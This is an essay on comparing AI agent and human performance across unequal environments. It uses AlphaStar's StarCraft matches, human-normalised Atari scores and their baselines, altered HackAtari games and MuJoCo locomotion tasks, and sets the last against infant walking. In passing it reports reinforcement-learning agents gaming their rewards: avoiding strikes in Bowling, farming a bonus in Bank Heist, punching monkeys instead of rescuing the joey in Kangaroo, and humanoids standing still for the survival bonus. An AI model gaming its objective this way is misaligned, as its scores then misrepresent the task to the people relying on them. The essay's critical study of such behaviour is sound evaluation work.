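# Comparing human and AI agent performance when the environments differ in difficulty

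## What does it mean to say that an agent performs at human level?

An AI agent is an artificial system that observes an environment, acts in it and earns a score for the result. The environment consists of the states, the rules, what the agent can observe and do, and how it is scored. Researchers have long judged agents by comparing their scores with people's, and many of the famous comparisons come from games, as Canaan, Salge and colleagues (2019) recount in *Leveling the Playing Field*. In the early 1990s TD-Gammon, a backgammon program from IBM, lost a 40-game series to the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, and DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol at Go in 2016.

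In those matches, both sides at least played on the same board. Many claims that an agent is "human-level" or "superhuman" compare the agent's score in one environment with skill that people learned and demonstrated in another, usually a much richer one.

If one runner covers five kilometres of flat track in 25 minutes and another takes 31 minutes over five kilometres of muddy hill path, we can't tell from the times who is the better runner, because each time depends on both the runner and the course. To rank them, we would need a race on one course, a third runner who has run both, or a good estimate of how much mud and gradient slow people down. An agent's score likewise depends on both its ability and the difficulty of its environment, so we need similar information to tell whether a score of 90% in one environment reflects more ability than 60% in another.

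### Complexity and difficulty

Complexity is a property of the environment and includes its number of states, its randomness, how much information it hides from the agent and how long the task lasts. Canaan and colleagues cite estimates that StarCraft, a computer war game, has about 10^1685 states, compared with roughly 10^170 for Go, and that a game lasts about 36,000 steps, compared with 200 for Go. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) proposed a more general measure that combines the length of a game's description in a formal language with the computing resources the game needs. A fixed opponent counts as part of the environment, so its program adds to the complexity.

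Difficulty is how likely a given group of test-takers is to fail, so it is undefined until the group is specified. Suppose a person and an agent both play a video game from the pixels on the screen. A person who sees a coin, a spider and a fire can guess which to collect, attack and avoid, while an agent without that knowledge has to find out. But when a player must judge whether an enemy is within range of a spell, the agent can measure the distance far more accurately than the person can. Canaan and colleagues' examples imply that the game's complexity is the same for both players, but its difficulty for each player changes from moment to moment, in opposite directions.

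*Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?* (2026) had AI systems write game-playing programs for 12 games and ranked the programs against human competitors on frozen ladders. AI-written programs reached first place in five of the six games with smaller rules, as measured in code, but in only one of the six with larger rules. Because the ranks are relative to people, this suggests that larger rules hindered the AI systems more than the human competitors. However, the games with larger rules may instead have attracted stronger human competitors, and 12 games are too few to determine which explanation is right.

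### Three claims in one phrase

A reader told that an agent is human-level at some game may take away any of three claims:

- the agent's final score equals a person's;
- the agent learned the game about as fast as a person would;
- the agent can do in the world what a person with that score can do.

A score by itself supports only a claim about scores, not one about learning speed or competence in the world. AlphaStar, the StarCraft agent that DeepMind presented in 2019, beat professionals, but it did not learn at human speed, since each agent in its training pool had gone through up to 200 years of play. Canaan and colleagues cite the roboticist Rodney Brooks's warning that people tend to infer competence from performance. We expect the best Go player in the world to manage on a board of a different size, or to be able to lose on purpose. That inference is sound for a person, but most game-playing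 systems of the time could not do such things without further training. Whether a score supports a conclusion is a question of validity, and the answer can differ between people and machines.

Even the modest claim needs a human baseline, which is the human result against which a study scores an agent, along with who was tested and how. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) attributes contradictory headlines partly to differences in these baselines. Some evaluations put the best agents at 50–70% of human performance, while language models of late 2024 scored around 90% on a broad academic test, but these results involved different tasks and different groups of people. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes using a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Such a sample would be a poor baseline for StarCraft,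 because most adults would score close to zero.

A human baseline may include help from AI. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether language models can build working AI agents, had two people attempt each task under conditions close to those of the agent being tested, with a soft limit of four hours. It also let them use an AI coding assistant. The agent trailed the stronger of the two attempts on most tasks. Comparing the agent with a person who has an AI assistant is arguably right for an employer, but it doesn't show what people can do unaided.

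Many studies report a human-normalised score, which sets random play at 0% and the human result at 100%. This score alone does not show who the human players were.

### Four ways in which a comparison can be unequal

An agent may be tested in a reduced version of the task and world that people face. OpenAI Five, OpenAI's team of agents for the battle game Dota 2, at first played with a small selection of the game's characters. Its couriers could not die, and the agents did not have to fight Roshan, a powerful monster that human teams plan decisive battles around. OpenAI had dropped most of these restrictions by the time the agents beat the world champions in April 2019, but it still limited the selection of characters.

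Smaller changes matter too. *CogArena* (2026) runs agents through psychology experiments and takes nearly all its numerical human baselines from published studies. It reports each result as the number of standard deviations from the human mean. If the new version of a task shifts the whole distribution of results, the agent's score changes even though its behaviour has not. The benchmark's documentation therefore warns against reading these scores as a comparison with people on the same platform.

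**The interface** covers what the test-taker sees and how fast and precisely it can act. OpenAI Five received the health and attack value of every unit in sight at every moment, whereas a human player has to click on the units one by one to see these values.

What the agent or the person already knows or assumes when the test begins (their prior) can decide the outcome. For example, an agent may have trained on a million recorded games, while a person arrives knowing that dragons are dangerous.

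The scoring rule can determine whether one group of teams appears to outperform another. *The Convention Gap* (2026) scored the same cooperative games in two ways. Under strict scoring, teams of one person and one AI averaged 7.2 points and all-AI teams averaged 10.7. Under partial scoring, the mixed teams averaged 12.1 and the all-AI teams 11.7, a difference that could be due to chance. A third mistake ended 57% of the mixed teams' games but only 26% of the all-AI teams' games, and the two rules presumably score such games differently.

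Readers can spot these inequalities more easily when a paper describes the task, the interface and the performance measure separately, as *Towards Game-Playing AI Benchmarks via Performance Reporting Standards* (2020) recommends.

Canaan and colleagues draw finer distinctions, listing seven dimensions of fairness. Input and output fairness concern the interface. Experience, knowledge and common-sense fairness concern what each side brings to the test. Compute and psychological fairness are harder to classify, because they concern how much the test-taker can calculate and whether it gets tired or afraid. We count such differences between human players as skill. Spectators praise a grandmaster for calculating further ahead or keeping calm, and it is not obvious why the same advantage becomes unfair in a machine.

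### AlphaStar's matches of 2019

The argument over the interface was especially sharp in the case of AlphaStar, DeepMind's agent for StarCraft II. In this game, two players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time, on a map that shows enemy forces only where a player's own units can see them. DeepMind's January 2019 announcement, *AlphaStar*, reported that the agent had beaten two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, by five games to nil each. All the games were on one map, and both sides played the same one of the game's three races. TLO normally specialised in a different race.

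AlphaStar received the game as a list of units and their properties. It could take in everything visible on the map at once, as if playing with the view zoomed out, while a human player sees one screenful and must keep moving the camera. DeepMind pointed out that AlphaStar averaged 277 actions a minute, against 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO. A few days later it clarified that rapid-fire keys had inflated TLO's figure and that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions sometimes exceeded those of both players. The bursts matter because a few seconds can decide a battle, and an average doesn't show how fast a player acts in those seconds.

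DeepMind then trained a version that had to move the camera. This version was almost as strong on DeepMind's internal ratings, so DeepMind concluded that the original agents had won through better decisions, not faster clicking or the raw interface. But a prototype of the camera version lost its exhibition match to MaNa. The prototype had trained for seven days, half as long as the league that produced the original agents, so its loss is weak evidence about whether the raw interface had helped them win.

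Many observers rejected DeepMind's account and held that AlphaStar had won through speed and accuracy beyond any human. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, thought this mostly correct but harder to establish than it looked. A former semi-professional player disagreed in a reader's comment, arguing that people can press keys as fast as AlphaStar acted but are held back by the time they need to work out which keys to press. On that view, playing fast is itself skill at StarCraft. Another reader replied that the game's designers had balanced its armies for human control. With inhuman control, an army that ought to lose can win, and the agent no longer needs the scouting and planning that made the game interesting to researchers.

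Both readers may well be right about StarCraft. They disagree about what the match was supposed to test. Madan (2020) sides with the second reader in *Considerations for comparing video-game AI agents with humans*, arguing that the interesting question is about strategy, since nobody would be surprised that a computer reacts faster than a person.

By October 2019 the developers had changed the conditions. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues concede that there is "no universally accepted notion of fairness" for real-time matches between people and computers, and say that they worked out their conditions with professional players and the game's publisher. The new agent saw the game through a camera-like view and could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds. According to DeepMind's second *AlphaStar* post (2019),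 one such action could register as up to three in the game's own tally, and camera movements also counted toward the limit. The agent's reactions were delayed by about 110 milliseconds of processing, plus the wait it had chosen before its next look at the game, which averaged 370 milliseconds.

Under these limits, AlphaStar played all three races on the public server, under anonymous accounts, and reached a rating above 99.8% of ranked players. TLO, who had advised on the restrictions, said that it felt fair. Some differences remained. The agent could select any set of units anywhere on the map, which people do less flexibly. Compared with people, it aimed more accurately outside the camera view and less accurately within it. In separate tests the camera view lowered performance, so playing without it had given the agent an advantage. Vinyals and colleagues add that anonymous play does not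 measure how the agent would fare against opponents who met it repeatedly and looked for its weaknesses. OpenAI Five's record suggests that this gap matters. It won 99.4% of its competitive games during four days of public play, yet one human team beat it ten times in a row.

### Performance and competence

*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies to this problem a distinction that psychologists and linguists have used for decades. Competence is what a system knows, and performance is what it does when prompted to show that knowledge. For example, English speakers who know how to conjugate "swim" still occasionally say "swimmed".

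The distinction matters because an agent can fail either because it lacks an ability or because something keeps it from using that ability. Babies drop their toys, which could mean that they don't know things fall or just that they have poor control of their hands. To test their knowledge without involving their hands, psychologists showed infants objects that seemed to float without support. The infants stared longer at these than at objects resting on a surface, as if surprised. They knew that things fall, but their poor hand control had hidden it. Removing an obstacle can also strengthen the evidence that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees cannot pronounce English, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, among people who taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which makes it much safer to say that he lacked the ability.

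Firestone applies the same reasoning to image-recognition networks, whose mistakes can look bizarre. One kind of network confidently labels a pattern of grey bars and swirls "crossword puzzle". No person would volunteer that answer, but the network has to pick from a fixed list of labels that doesn't include "grey bars". When experimenters gave people a short list of the same labels, people agreed with the network more often than chance. A tester can also impose human limits on the machine, as AlphaStar's camera and action cap did. Sometimes a fair test gives each side different material. Researchers had found that people recognise a cropped image almost perfectly until the crop shrinks past a critical size, whereas the networks' performance declined gradually. But those crops came from experiments on people. When the networks were tested on crops selected for them, they showed the same sudden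 drop.

Some differences remain after all this. On one puzzle that asks whether two shapes are the same, people needed six examples, while the best network of one common type could not get significantly above chance after a million. Both had the same two possible answers, and differences in eyesight did not explain the gap, so Firestone concludes that networks of that type really lacked the ability. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) extends the distinction between lacking an ability and failing to show it to language models.

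An easy environment or a generous interface can make an agent look more capable than it is, as the full view of the map may have done for AlphaStar, while a poor interface can make it look less capable, as the fixed list of labels did. The choice of human standard can also put the machine at a disadvantage. Buckner (2019), in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that critics often score machines against an inflated idea of human competence, after checking the machine's result far more sceptically than the human one.

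Canaan and colleagues argue that a completely fair contest is impossible, since a machine equal to a person on all seven dimensions would in effect be a flesh-and-blood human with a human history. That seems right, and it means that performance in a game can't establish general human-level intelligence. It matters less for narrower claims. Firestone asks only that the tester deal with the differences that might explain the result, and those depend on the claim. Someone who wants to know whether AlphaStar plans better than MaNa must first deal with differences in how the two see the game and how fast they act. For an engineer who wants a controller that reacts faster than any person, speed is part of what the test should measure.

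## What does a human-normalised Atari score measure?

The best-known human-normalised scores come from games for the Atari 2600, a home console released in 1977. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) introduced software for testing AI agents on these games. The software runs the original games on a modern computer, sends each screen image to an agent, carries out the agent's joystick moves and reports the points it earns.

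Bellemare and colleagues wanted to compare general algorithms, by which they meant algorithms that can learn many different tasks without an engineer adapting them to each one. Researchers who invent their own test tasks may favour their own method, even unintentionally. Using Atari games avoided this problem because other people had already written more than 500 of them, in many genres, to entertain human players. Bellemare and colleagues tuned their methods on five games and then tested them on 50 others, so that a method could not do well merely because its designers had fitted it to the test.

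The games are simple, which the researchers saw as an advantage. The console has 128 bytes of working memory, a screen of 160 by 210 pixels, and a joystick and button that allow 18 different actions. Even so, an agent can't check every possible sequence of actions in advance, because doing so for one second of play would take about 10^75 steps.

Bellemare and colleagues collected little human data. One beginner, who had never played an Atari 2600 game, played selected games five times each, and the researchers said they did not intend to provide "exhaustive or accurate human-level benchmarks". The best learning method beat the beginner in all five games in their summary. An agent that repeats one fixed action for the whole game also beat the beginner in two of them, scoring 650 to 620 in Asterix and 160 to 156 in Seaquest, so a score above the beginner's is not evidence of superhuman play.

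### The formula

The comparison with people became prominent in 2015 with DeepMind's deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that takes in the pixels on the screen and estimates how many points each joystick action will eventually bring. DeepMind trained it on 49 games, with the same design and settings for each, and reported that it played at a level comparable to a professional games tester's.

Scores in these games are on wildly different scales. A game of Pong ends at 21 points, while a good player of Asterix can reach a million. To put them on one scale, Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* gives this formula:

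normalised score = 100 × (agent − random) / (human − random)

Here "random" is the score from pressing buttons at random, and "human" is the score of the human reference.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. The standard reference scores are 1.7 for random play and 30.5 for the human, so an agent that scores 400 gets a normalised score of 398.3 / 28.8, or about 1,383%. In Private Eye, a game of exploration across many scenes, the reference scores are 24.9 for random play and 69,571 for the human, so an agent that scores 15,000 gets about 22%. An agent with both results would have a mean normalised score of about 702% across the two games.

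This agent has a high mean score even though it is far worse than the person at one of its two games. The mean is high because the human reference in Breakout is only 28.8 points above random play. Whenever that gap is small, a modest number of extra points becomes a very large percentage, so the mean does not show that the agent plays seven times as well as a person.

Researchers therefore often report the median, which is the middle score when the games are ranked by score. An extremely high score in Breakout doesn't skew the median, but it can also mask a very low score in Private Eye. An agent could score zero in 28 of 57 games and still have a median above 100%.

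Another remedy is to cap each game's score before averaging. With a cap of 100%, our agent averages 61%, which is a much fairer summary of one success and one failure. However, every Breakout score above 30.5 now counts the same, so the average no longer shows progress beyond the human reference.

### Who the human was

DeepMind's human reference scores in 2015 came from a professional games tester, who used the same emulator as its agent, DQN. The tester could not pause, save or reload, and played without sound because DQN received none. After about two hours of practice at each game, the tester played roughly 20 episodes of at most five minutes each, and DeepMind averaged the scores. DeepMind counted 75% of the tester's average score as human level, and DQN reached that level in 29 of the 49 games.

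The human baseline was modest, even though the test conditions were careful. The tester played games professionally but had practised each Atari game for only two hours. In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) label this baseline "beginner". They argue that it is far from representative of the best human players, and that claims of superhuman performance based on it are misleading.

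They replaced it with human world records, which they found for 58 of their 61 games. On the old scale, the world records have a median of about 4,400% and a mean of about 99,300%. Rainbow, which combines six improvements to DQN, had a median of about 200% and a mean of about 800%.

The median is a better summary than the mean, which has the same problem as our Breakout example to a much greater degree. In Video Pinball, the old human reference is fewer than 2,000 points above random play, while the world record is above 89 million. That game alone accounts for roughly four-fifths of the mean.

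Toromanoff and colleagues then set the 100% mark at the world record. With no limit on playing time, Rainbow's median score fell to 2.8%, and their improved version of Rainbow reached 3.1%. In half the games, even the improved version got no more than about 3% of the way from random play to the record, though it beat the record in four games.

Human-normalised scores depend heavily on playing time. Human players set the records over several hours, whereas most studies of the time stopped an agent after 30 minutes and some after five. In an easy game such as Atlantis, a trained agent never dies, so it scores about six times as many points in 30 minutes as in five. If a study compares a 30-minute agent score in such a game with a five-minute human score, most of the agent's lead may come from the extra time.

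Some of the agents' shortfall came from their training, which capped each reward at one point to keep learning stable across games with different scoring scales. In Bowling, the large reward for a run of strikes therefore counted no more than a single pin, so the agent learned to avoid strikes and knock the pins down one at a time. In Bank Heist, the agent found a bonus that kept reappearing and spent the game collecting it. Both strategies would seem strange to a person, but they did well under the capped rewards.

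A world record is a sensible baseline for testing whether an agent plays better than any human, but a bad one for testing whether it plays at human level. The record is the best single performance anyone has registered, and Toromanoff and colleagues compared it with an agent's average over 100 episodes. A person's average would also look poor against their own best score, and even worse against the world record. An agent that scores 20% of the record might well beat nearly everyone who has owned the console.

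Later work adopted the new baseline. *GDI* (2021), for example, reports capped scores relative to the records. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) lists four stronger agents, trained on 200 million to 10 billion frames, with median scores between about 25% and 51% of the record.

The same table shows how much a single summary figure leaves out. In Assault, the four agents' raw scores ranged from about 31,000 to 97,000, but all four are capped at 200%. The agent with the highest median scored only about 1% of the record in Amidar.

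### Making the games easier

Agents usually play the same game in the test as in training, so a high score could come from a habit that works only in that exact version. Changing the human reference would not fix this problem. If an agent scored lower on a harder version, we could not tell whether it had learned such a habit or just faced a more difficult task, because people also do worse when a game gets harder.

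Making a game easier gives a more informative test than making it harder or leaving its difficulty unclear. If people do better after the change but the agent does much worse, the agent didn't fail because the game became harder for a competent player. It must have relied on something that the change removed.

In Pong, for example, the computer-controlled opponent moves its paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below, so the paddle's position is a good guide to the ball's height. Earlier work found that agents exploit this. Maps of which parts of the screen influenced an agent highlighted the ball and both paddles, which wrongly suggested that the agent was following the ball as a person would.

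Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, built a collection of altered games called HackAtari. They had no access to the games' source code, so they changed values in the console's memory during play. In their altered Pong, the opponent stands still after returning the ball, until the player hits it back. This ought to make the opponent easier to beat, but DQN's average result went from winning by 19 points to losing by 15.

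The collection has more than 200 variations. For the comparison with people, the researchers chose one variation of each of 15 games and recruited participants online, of whom 128 remained after exclusions. Each person practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes as a test, and then played its variation for 15 minutes. Their bonus depended on their scores.

The agents had trained on the original games but not the altered versions, mostly for 200 million frames, or about 39 days of continuous play. They included DQN, two of its variants, C51, PPO and IMPALA. C51 predicts a range of possible future scores, PPO adjusts its choice of actions directly, and IMPALA uses a larger network and learns from many copies of the game at once.

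The table gives typical raw scores on the original and altered games for people and two of the agents.

| Game | Change | People | DQN | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amidar | player's character looks different | 115 → 360 | 867 → 71 | 1,215 → 205 |
| Asterix | Obelix replaces Asterix | 1,358 → 20,384 | 10,212 → 3,812 | 3,543 → 240,218 |
| Bank Heist | two police cars replace banks; robberies pay more | 269 → 242 | 1,064 → 0 | 388 → 0 |
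| Bowling | only the top two pins | 110 → 192 | 34 → 41 | 45 → 62 |
| Boxing | player is red | −3 → −1 | 92 → −2 | 94 → −3 |
| Breakout | paddle and ball are red | 8 → 10 | 123 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Freeway | cars stand still | 18 → 36 | 27 → 0 | 33 → 35 |
| Frostbite | ice floes line up and stay still | 1,373 → 7,540 | 5,431 → 198 | 281 → 0 |
| Kangaroo | no monkeys or coconuts | 460 → 2,431 | 9,669 → 19 | 6,244 → 0 |
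| Ms. Pac-Man | different maze | 997 → 674 | 4,232 → 602 | 3,652 → 631 |
| Pong | opponent waits | −15 → −12 | 19 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| River Raid | player can fire only when necessary | 2,407 → 13,223 | 14,030 → 757 | 17,421 → 1,656 |
| Seaquest | no enemies | 2,626 → 12,192 | 5,916 → 268 | 951 → 0 |
| Space Invaders | shields move three pixels | 238 → 287 | 4,173 → 475 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
| Star Gunner | no mountains | 2,436 → 2,937 | 59,269 → 50,838 | 166,881 → 171,169 |

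People improved in 13 of the 15 games, and by a large margin in 11. They did slightly worse in Bank Heist and clearly worse in Ms. Pac-Man, where tiredness or a memorised route may have hurt them. Of the agents that see only pixels, IMPALA lost the least performance, but it still lost more than half in ten games.

DQN outscored the participants in 14 of the 15 original games. It outscored them in only two of the altered games, although the differences in Boxing, Pong and Ms. Pac-Man were small.

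Raw scores can mislead when a change to a game also makes points easier or harder to earn. The score from random play in Asterix rises from about 220 points to 2,060 when Obelix replaces Asterix, so part of every player's gain comes from easier scoring. Delfosse and colleagues account for this by subtracting the random-play score from each score before they calculate the change in performance.

Some of the failures reflect how the agent perceives the screen more than how well it plays. Turning a boxer red makes no difference to a person who can see which boxer they control, but it gives a network trained on pixels an image unlike any in its training. The agent may still know how to box, so Firestone's distinction between performance and competence applies here. To separate the two, Delfosse and colleagues also tested agents whose input marks out the objects on the screen and omits irrelevant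 detail. One of these scored 96 in Boxing both before and after the colour change.

In Kangaroo, the player is supposed to guide a mother kangaroo up to her joey, and can earn points on the way by punching monkeys. When the monkeys were removed, the same kind of agent went from 8,425 points to zero, because it had learned to prioritise the monkeys over the rescue. The original score therefore did not measure performance at the rescue, which a person would have assumed was the task.

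SCoBots, agents built from decision trees over listed objects, lost the least overall. This is less impressive because their scores were often low to begin with, including zero in Kangaroo.

We can't estimate from this experiment how often agents fail when a game gets easier, since the researchers chose the 15 variations partly because most agents did badly on them. Every type of agent also did worse on a wider set of about 30 variations across 17 games. But IMPALA's average on the altered games stayed above the standard human reference, and some changes didn't lower scores. For example, DQN scored slightly higher in Breakout when all the bricks were red.

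The people also had an advantage, because they played the altered game last, after half an hour of practice, and could keep learning during the test. The agents could not learn during the test. Some of the human improvement surely came from practice, so the contrast in the table looks larger than it would if the people had also stopped learning. But human practice can't explain why agents with 39 days of experience fell to zero in a game without enemies.

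The paper's title is stronger than its evidence supports. Delfosse and colleagues define intelligence in a footnote as the ability to adapt to simplifications of this kind, and they tested agents that had each trained on a single fixed version of a game. An agent trained on many versions might do much better. The results do undermine the inference from a human-level score to a human-like understanding of the game.

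### What a fixed reference is good for

Researchers who only want to know which of two algorithms learns better can ignore much of this. Within one game, the formula subtracts one constant and divides by another, so the agent with more points always gets the higher percentage, regardless of which human set the reference score. A fixed reference also costs nothing to reuse and puts scores from every game in a common unit. Hiring new testers for each study would be expensive and make new results harder to compare with old ones.

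The old values are still used for this purpose. In *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (July 2026), Lu, Xia and colleagues studied agents that learn partly by practising inside a simulation of the game that the agents build themselves. The researchers froze those simulations and trained new players entirely inside them, using 26 games from a benchmark that allows about two hours of real play. For an agent called DreamerV3, the new player did worse than the original agent in 23 of the 26 games. Lu and colleagues divided each difference in score by the gap between the human and random scores to show all the games on one chart. Using a weaker or stronger human player as the reference would not have changed the count of 23, and they draw no conclusion about people.

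This defence holds only if the agents themselves play under the same conditions. When Toromanoff and colleagues retrained Rainbow with standard settings, its median score relative to the world records fell from 4.2% to 2.6%. The changes included occasionally repeating the agent's last action, so that it could not succeed by memorising a sequence, and no longer telling it when it had lost a life. The drop was almost as large as the difference between DQN and Rainbow when both were trained in the same way. If two algorithms are ranked using scores copied from different papers, the ranking may therefore reflect the settings rather than the algorithms.

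The choice of human can also change how agents rank by their mean normalised score over several games. Suppose a second agent scores only 200 in Breakout but matches the standard human reference in Private Eye. Its mean against that reference is 394%, well behind the first agent's 702%. Against the world records, which are 864 in Breakout and 101,800 in Private Eye, the first agent averages about 30% and the second about 46%. The ranking reverses because the reference determines how much each point in a game adds to the mean.

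The defence does not support a claim about people, which depends on who set the 100% mark. On the original version of Seaquest, DQN's 5,916 points can convert to very different percentages, depending on the person we compare it with. Every row of the table uses 68.4 points as the score for random play.

| Human reference in Seaquest | Human score | DQN's normalised score |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner, 2012 | 156 | about 6,700% |
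| Online participants, 2025 | 2,626 | 229% |
| Standard reference | 42,055 | 14% |
| World record | 999,999 | 0.6% |

These people had different amounts of practice and played for different lengths of time, so the table doesn't cleanly measure human skill. But DQN looks superhuman at Seaquest when compared with the scores in the first two rows, and hopeless when compared with those in the last two.

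## How do MuJoCo tasks compare with moving in the real world?

People can play the video game Seaquest, so researchers can compare an agent's score with a human's, even if they choose the human badly. Many of the standard tests of movement have no human score. They run in MuJoCo (short for "multi-joint dynamics with contact"), a physics simulator. MuJoCo calculates how a body made of rigid parts and motorised joints moves from one instant to the next as the motors push and the feet hit the ground.

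In 2016 OpenAI released Gym, a collection of test environments that included several MuJoCo bodies that have to move forward: a swimmer, a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker, a four-legged "ant", a flat "half-cheetah" and a humanoid. These tasks became the usual tests for methods that learn continuous control, in which the agent sets forces of any strength instead of choosing from a few buttons.

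### The Humanoid task

In Gym's Humanoid task, the body starts upright on a flat floor, in nearly the same pose every time. At each step the agent receives a list of 376 numbers, including the exact position and speed of every joint. It then sets 17 torques, the twisting forces that the motors apply at the joints. An attempt lasts at most 1,000 steps, or 15 seconds of simulated time.

The agent earns reward for forward speed, plus 5 points for every time step in which the body stays up, minus a small penalty for effort. When the body falls, the attempt ends and the agent loses the points it could still have earned. The simulator then sets the body upright for the next attempt. Falls never break anything, the motors don't overheat, and there is no battery to run down.

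Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, point out that a humanoid earns almost 5,000 points just by standing still for a whole attempt. Earlier work had counted 5,280 points as success, but they thought this was too low to show that the humanoid could walk, so they used 6,000. Because of the bonus for staying up, their training method also kept finding controllers that made the humanoid stand still for all 1,000 steps, so they removed the bonus until the final evaluation.

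No person could take this test, because it requires reading 376 numbers and setting 17 torques about 67 times a second. If experimenters built easier controls, they would mostly be measuring skill with those controls. The browser game QWOP suggests the likely result. Its players move a sprinter's thighs and calves with four keys, and they usually fall over within a few metres despite having walked for decades.

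A MuJoCo score has no natural 100% mark. Researchers compare it with other agents' scores or with a threshold they chose themselves, and neither comparison can show that an agent moves as well as a person.

### How simple a controller is enough

Most researchers in 2017 trained neural networks with several layers on these tasks. Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control*, tried something much simpler. A policy is the rule that turns what an agent observes into what it does. In a linear policy, each torque is just a weighted sum of the observations, plus a constant:

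torque on the left knee = w₁ × knee angle + w₂ × knee speed + w₃ × hip angle + … + constant

Such a policy has no memory and makes no plans. Training consists of finding good values for its weights, which may be very few. The swimmer has eight observations and two motors, so its policy needs only 16 weights and two constants.

Mania and colleagues kept the linear policy, without the constants, and simplified the training as well. Their method is a form of random search, which starts with every weight at zero and repeats three steps:

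1. Make a small random change to all the weights, and test the policy twice, once with the change added and once with it subtracted.
2. Do the same with other random changes.
3. Move the weights towards the versions that earned more reward, and move them further where the difference in reward was larger.

They added a few refinements, such as putting all the observations on a common scale and ignoring changes that did badly in both directions.

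| Task | Linear policy (2017) | Neural network (2017) | Linear policy found by random search (2018) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 366 | 131 | 365 |
| Hopper | 3,651 | 3,668 | 3,909 |
| Half-cheetah | 4,149 | 4,800 | 6,722 |
| Walker | 5,234 | 5,594 | 11,389 |
| Ant | 4,607 | 5,007 | 5,146 |
| Humanoid | 6,440 | 6,482 | 11,600 |

In 2017 the linear policies beat the neural networks on the swimmer and came within 14% of them on every other task. The two linear policies for the humanoid differ proportionally more in the points they earn for moving than in their total scores. If both stay up for the whole attempt, each gets about 5,000 points for not falling, which leaves roughly 1,400 points for moving for the first policy and 6,600 for the second.

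The last column makes random search look better than it usually does, because it shows the best result from all the settings that Mania and colleagues tried. When they repeated the training 100 times with different random numbers, random search succeeded about 70% of the time on most tasks but only 20% on the walker. A newer neural-network method also scored more than twice as high as random search on the half-cheetah after the same amount of practice. Still, half of the 100 Humanoid runs passed 6,000 points within 21 minutes on a single machine with 48 processors. Some runs produced humanoids that hopped on one leg, walked backwards or moved in a swirling motion, all of which count as forward movement under the scoring rule.

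It would be a mistake to conclude that walking is easy. The simulated physics is complex, with many joints and with feet that keep gaining and losing contact with the floor. But a complex environment can have a simple solution, and a weighted sum turns out to be enough for moving forward on a flat floor, from a good starting pose, with exact knowledge of every joint. (The size of the smallest successful controller is only a rough guide to difficulty, for which researchers have proposed more formal measures.)

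Rajeswaran and colleagues showed how much the agents' performance depends on those conditions. Their walker walked well from an upright start, but a small push could make it fall, and then it couldn't get up. The swimmer couldn't return to its original heading after they changed it. The agents had practised in only a narrow range of positions because every attempt began in nearly the same pose and ended if the agent fell.

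The researchers then made the tasks harder. Some attempts began with the walker lying on the ground, falls no longer ended an attempt, and some bodies were heavier or had weaker motors. Agents trained under these conditions learned to get up, and they coped better with pushes, which they had not experienced in training. A linear policy could also get the walker up and moving forward, but it didn't learn to walk as efficiently as more flexible policies did, although the two kinds had differed little on the original task.

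Since these experiments, researchers have continued to report results on updated versions of the Gym tasks, but by 2025 they had also adopted harder collections. In *FastTD3*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) trained humanoids on three of them: HumanoidBench, Isaac Lab and MuJoCo Playground. The humanoid in HumanoidBench has two hands, and its tasks include opening a door and moving a package. Their method solved a range of HumanoidBench tasks in under three hours on one graphics processor. The newer tasks cover more of what people do with their bodies, but the agents still practise in a simulator, and people still can't take the tests.

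### How infants learn to walk

Psychologists long measured infants' walking in a similarly simple setting, by coaxing them along a straight, even path. In *How Do You Learn to Walk?*, Adolph, Cole and colleagues (2012) instead filmed infants playing for up to an hour in a laboratory playroom with toys, stairs and a small slide, while a caregiver stayed with them. The researchers counted the infants' steps and falls. According to Jarrett (2012), in *Why do toddlers bother learning to walk?*, the study covered 151 infants, some still crawling.

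The infants averaged 2,368 steps, 701 metres and 17 falls an hour, although they spent only about a third of the time moving. If infants kept up this pace all day, they would take about 14,000 steps and fall about 100 times in six hours. But the pace depends on the situation. Adolph told Chodosh (2019) that infants took about 4,000 steps an hour when their caregivers weren't playing with them.

Infants usually don't walk straight ahead. In a later review, *Development (of Walking)*, Adolph, Hoch and Cole (2018) report that 73% of infants' paths are curved and 82% of their bouts of walking include backward or sideways steps. Between 30% and 50% of bouts last only one to three steps. Infants walk on carpet, linoleum, stairs and slopes, and most of the time they aren't heading for any particular place.

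Infants' bodies change as well. An infant can wake up nearly two centimetres taller than the day before, and a nappy or a toy in one hand is enough to disturb a new walker's balance, so infants can't just memorise which surfaces are safe. When experimenters set new walkers down at the top of a steep slope, they walked over the edge about half the time, even though as crawlers they had learned to slide down safely. Adolph and colleagues conclude that infants "solve a completely different problem" from the one roboticists usually set.

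The table lists what an infant has to deal with and what the standard Humanoid task supplies or leaves out.

| | Simulated humanoid | Infant |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the body | exact numbers at every step | must be sensed |
| Body | never changes | grows, and may be carrying or wearing something |
| Ground | flat and uniform | carpet, stairs, slopes, toys underfoot |
| Start | upright | often sitting or lying down |
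| After a fall | the simulator resets the body | the infant gets up, possibly hurt |
| Goal | move forward | decide whether to move, where and how |

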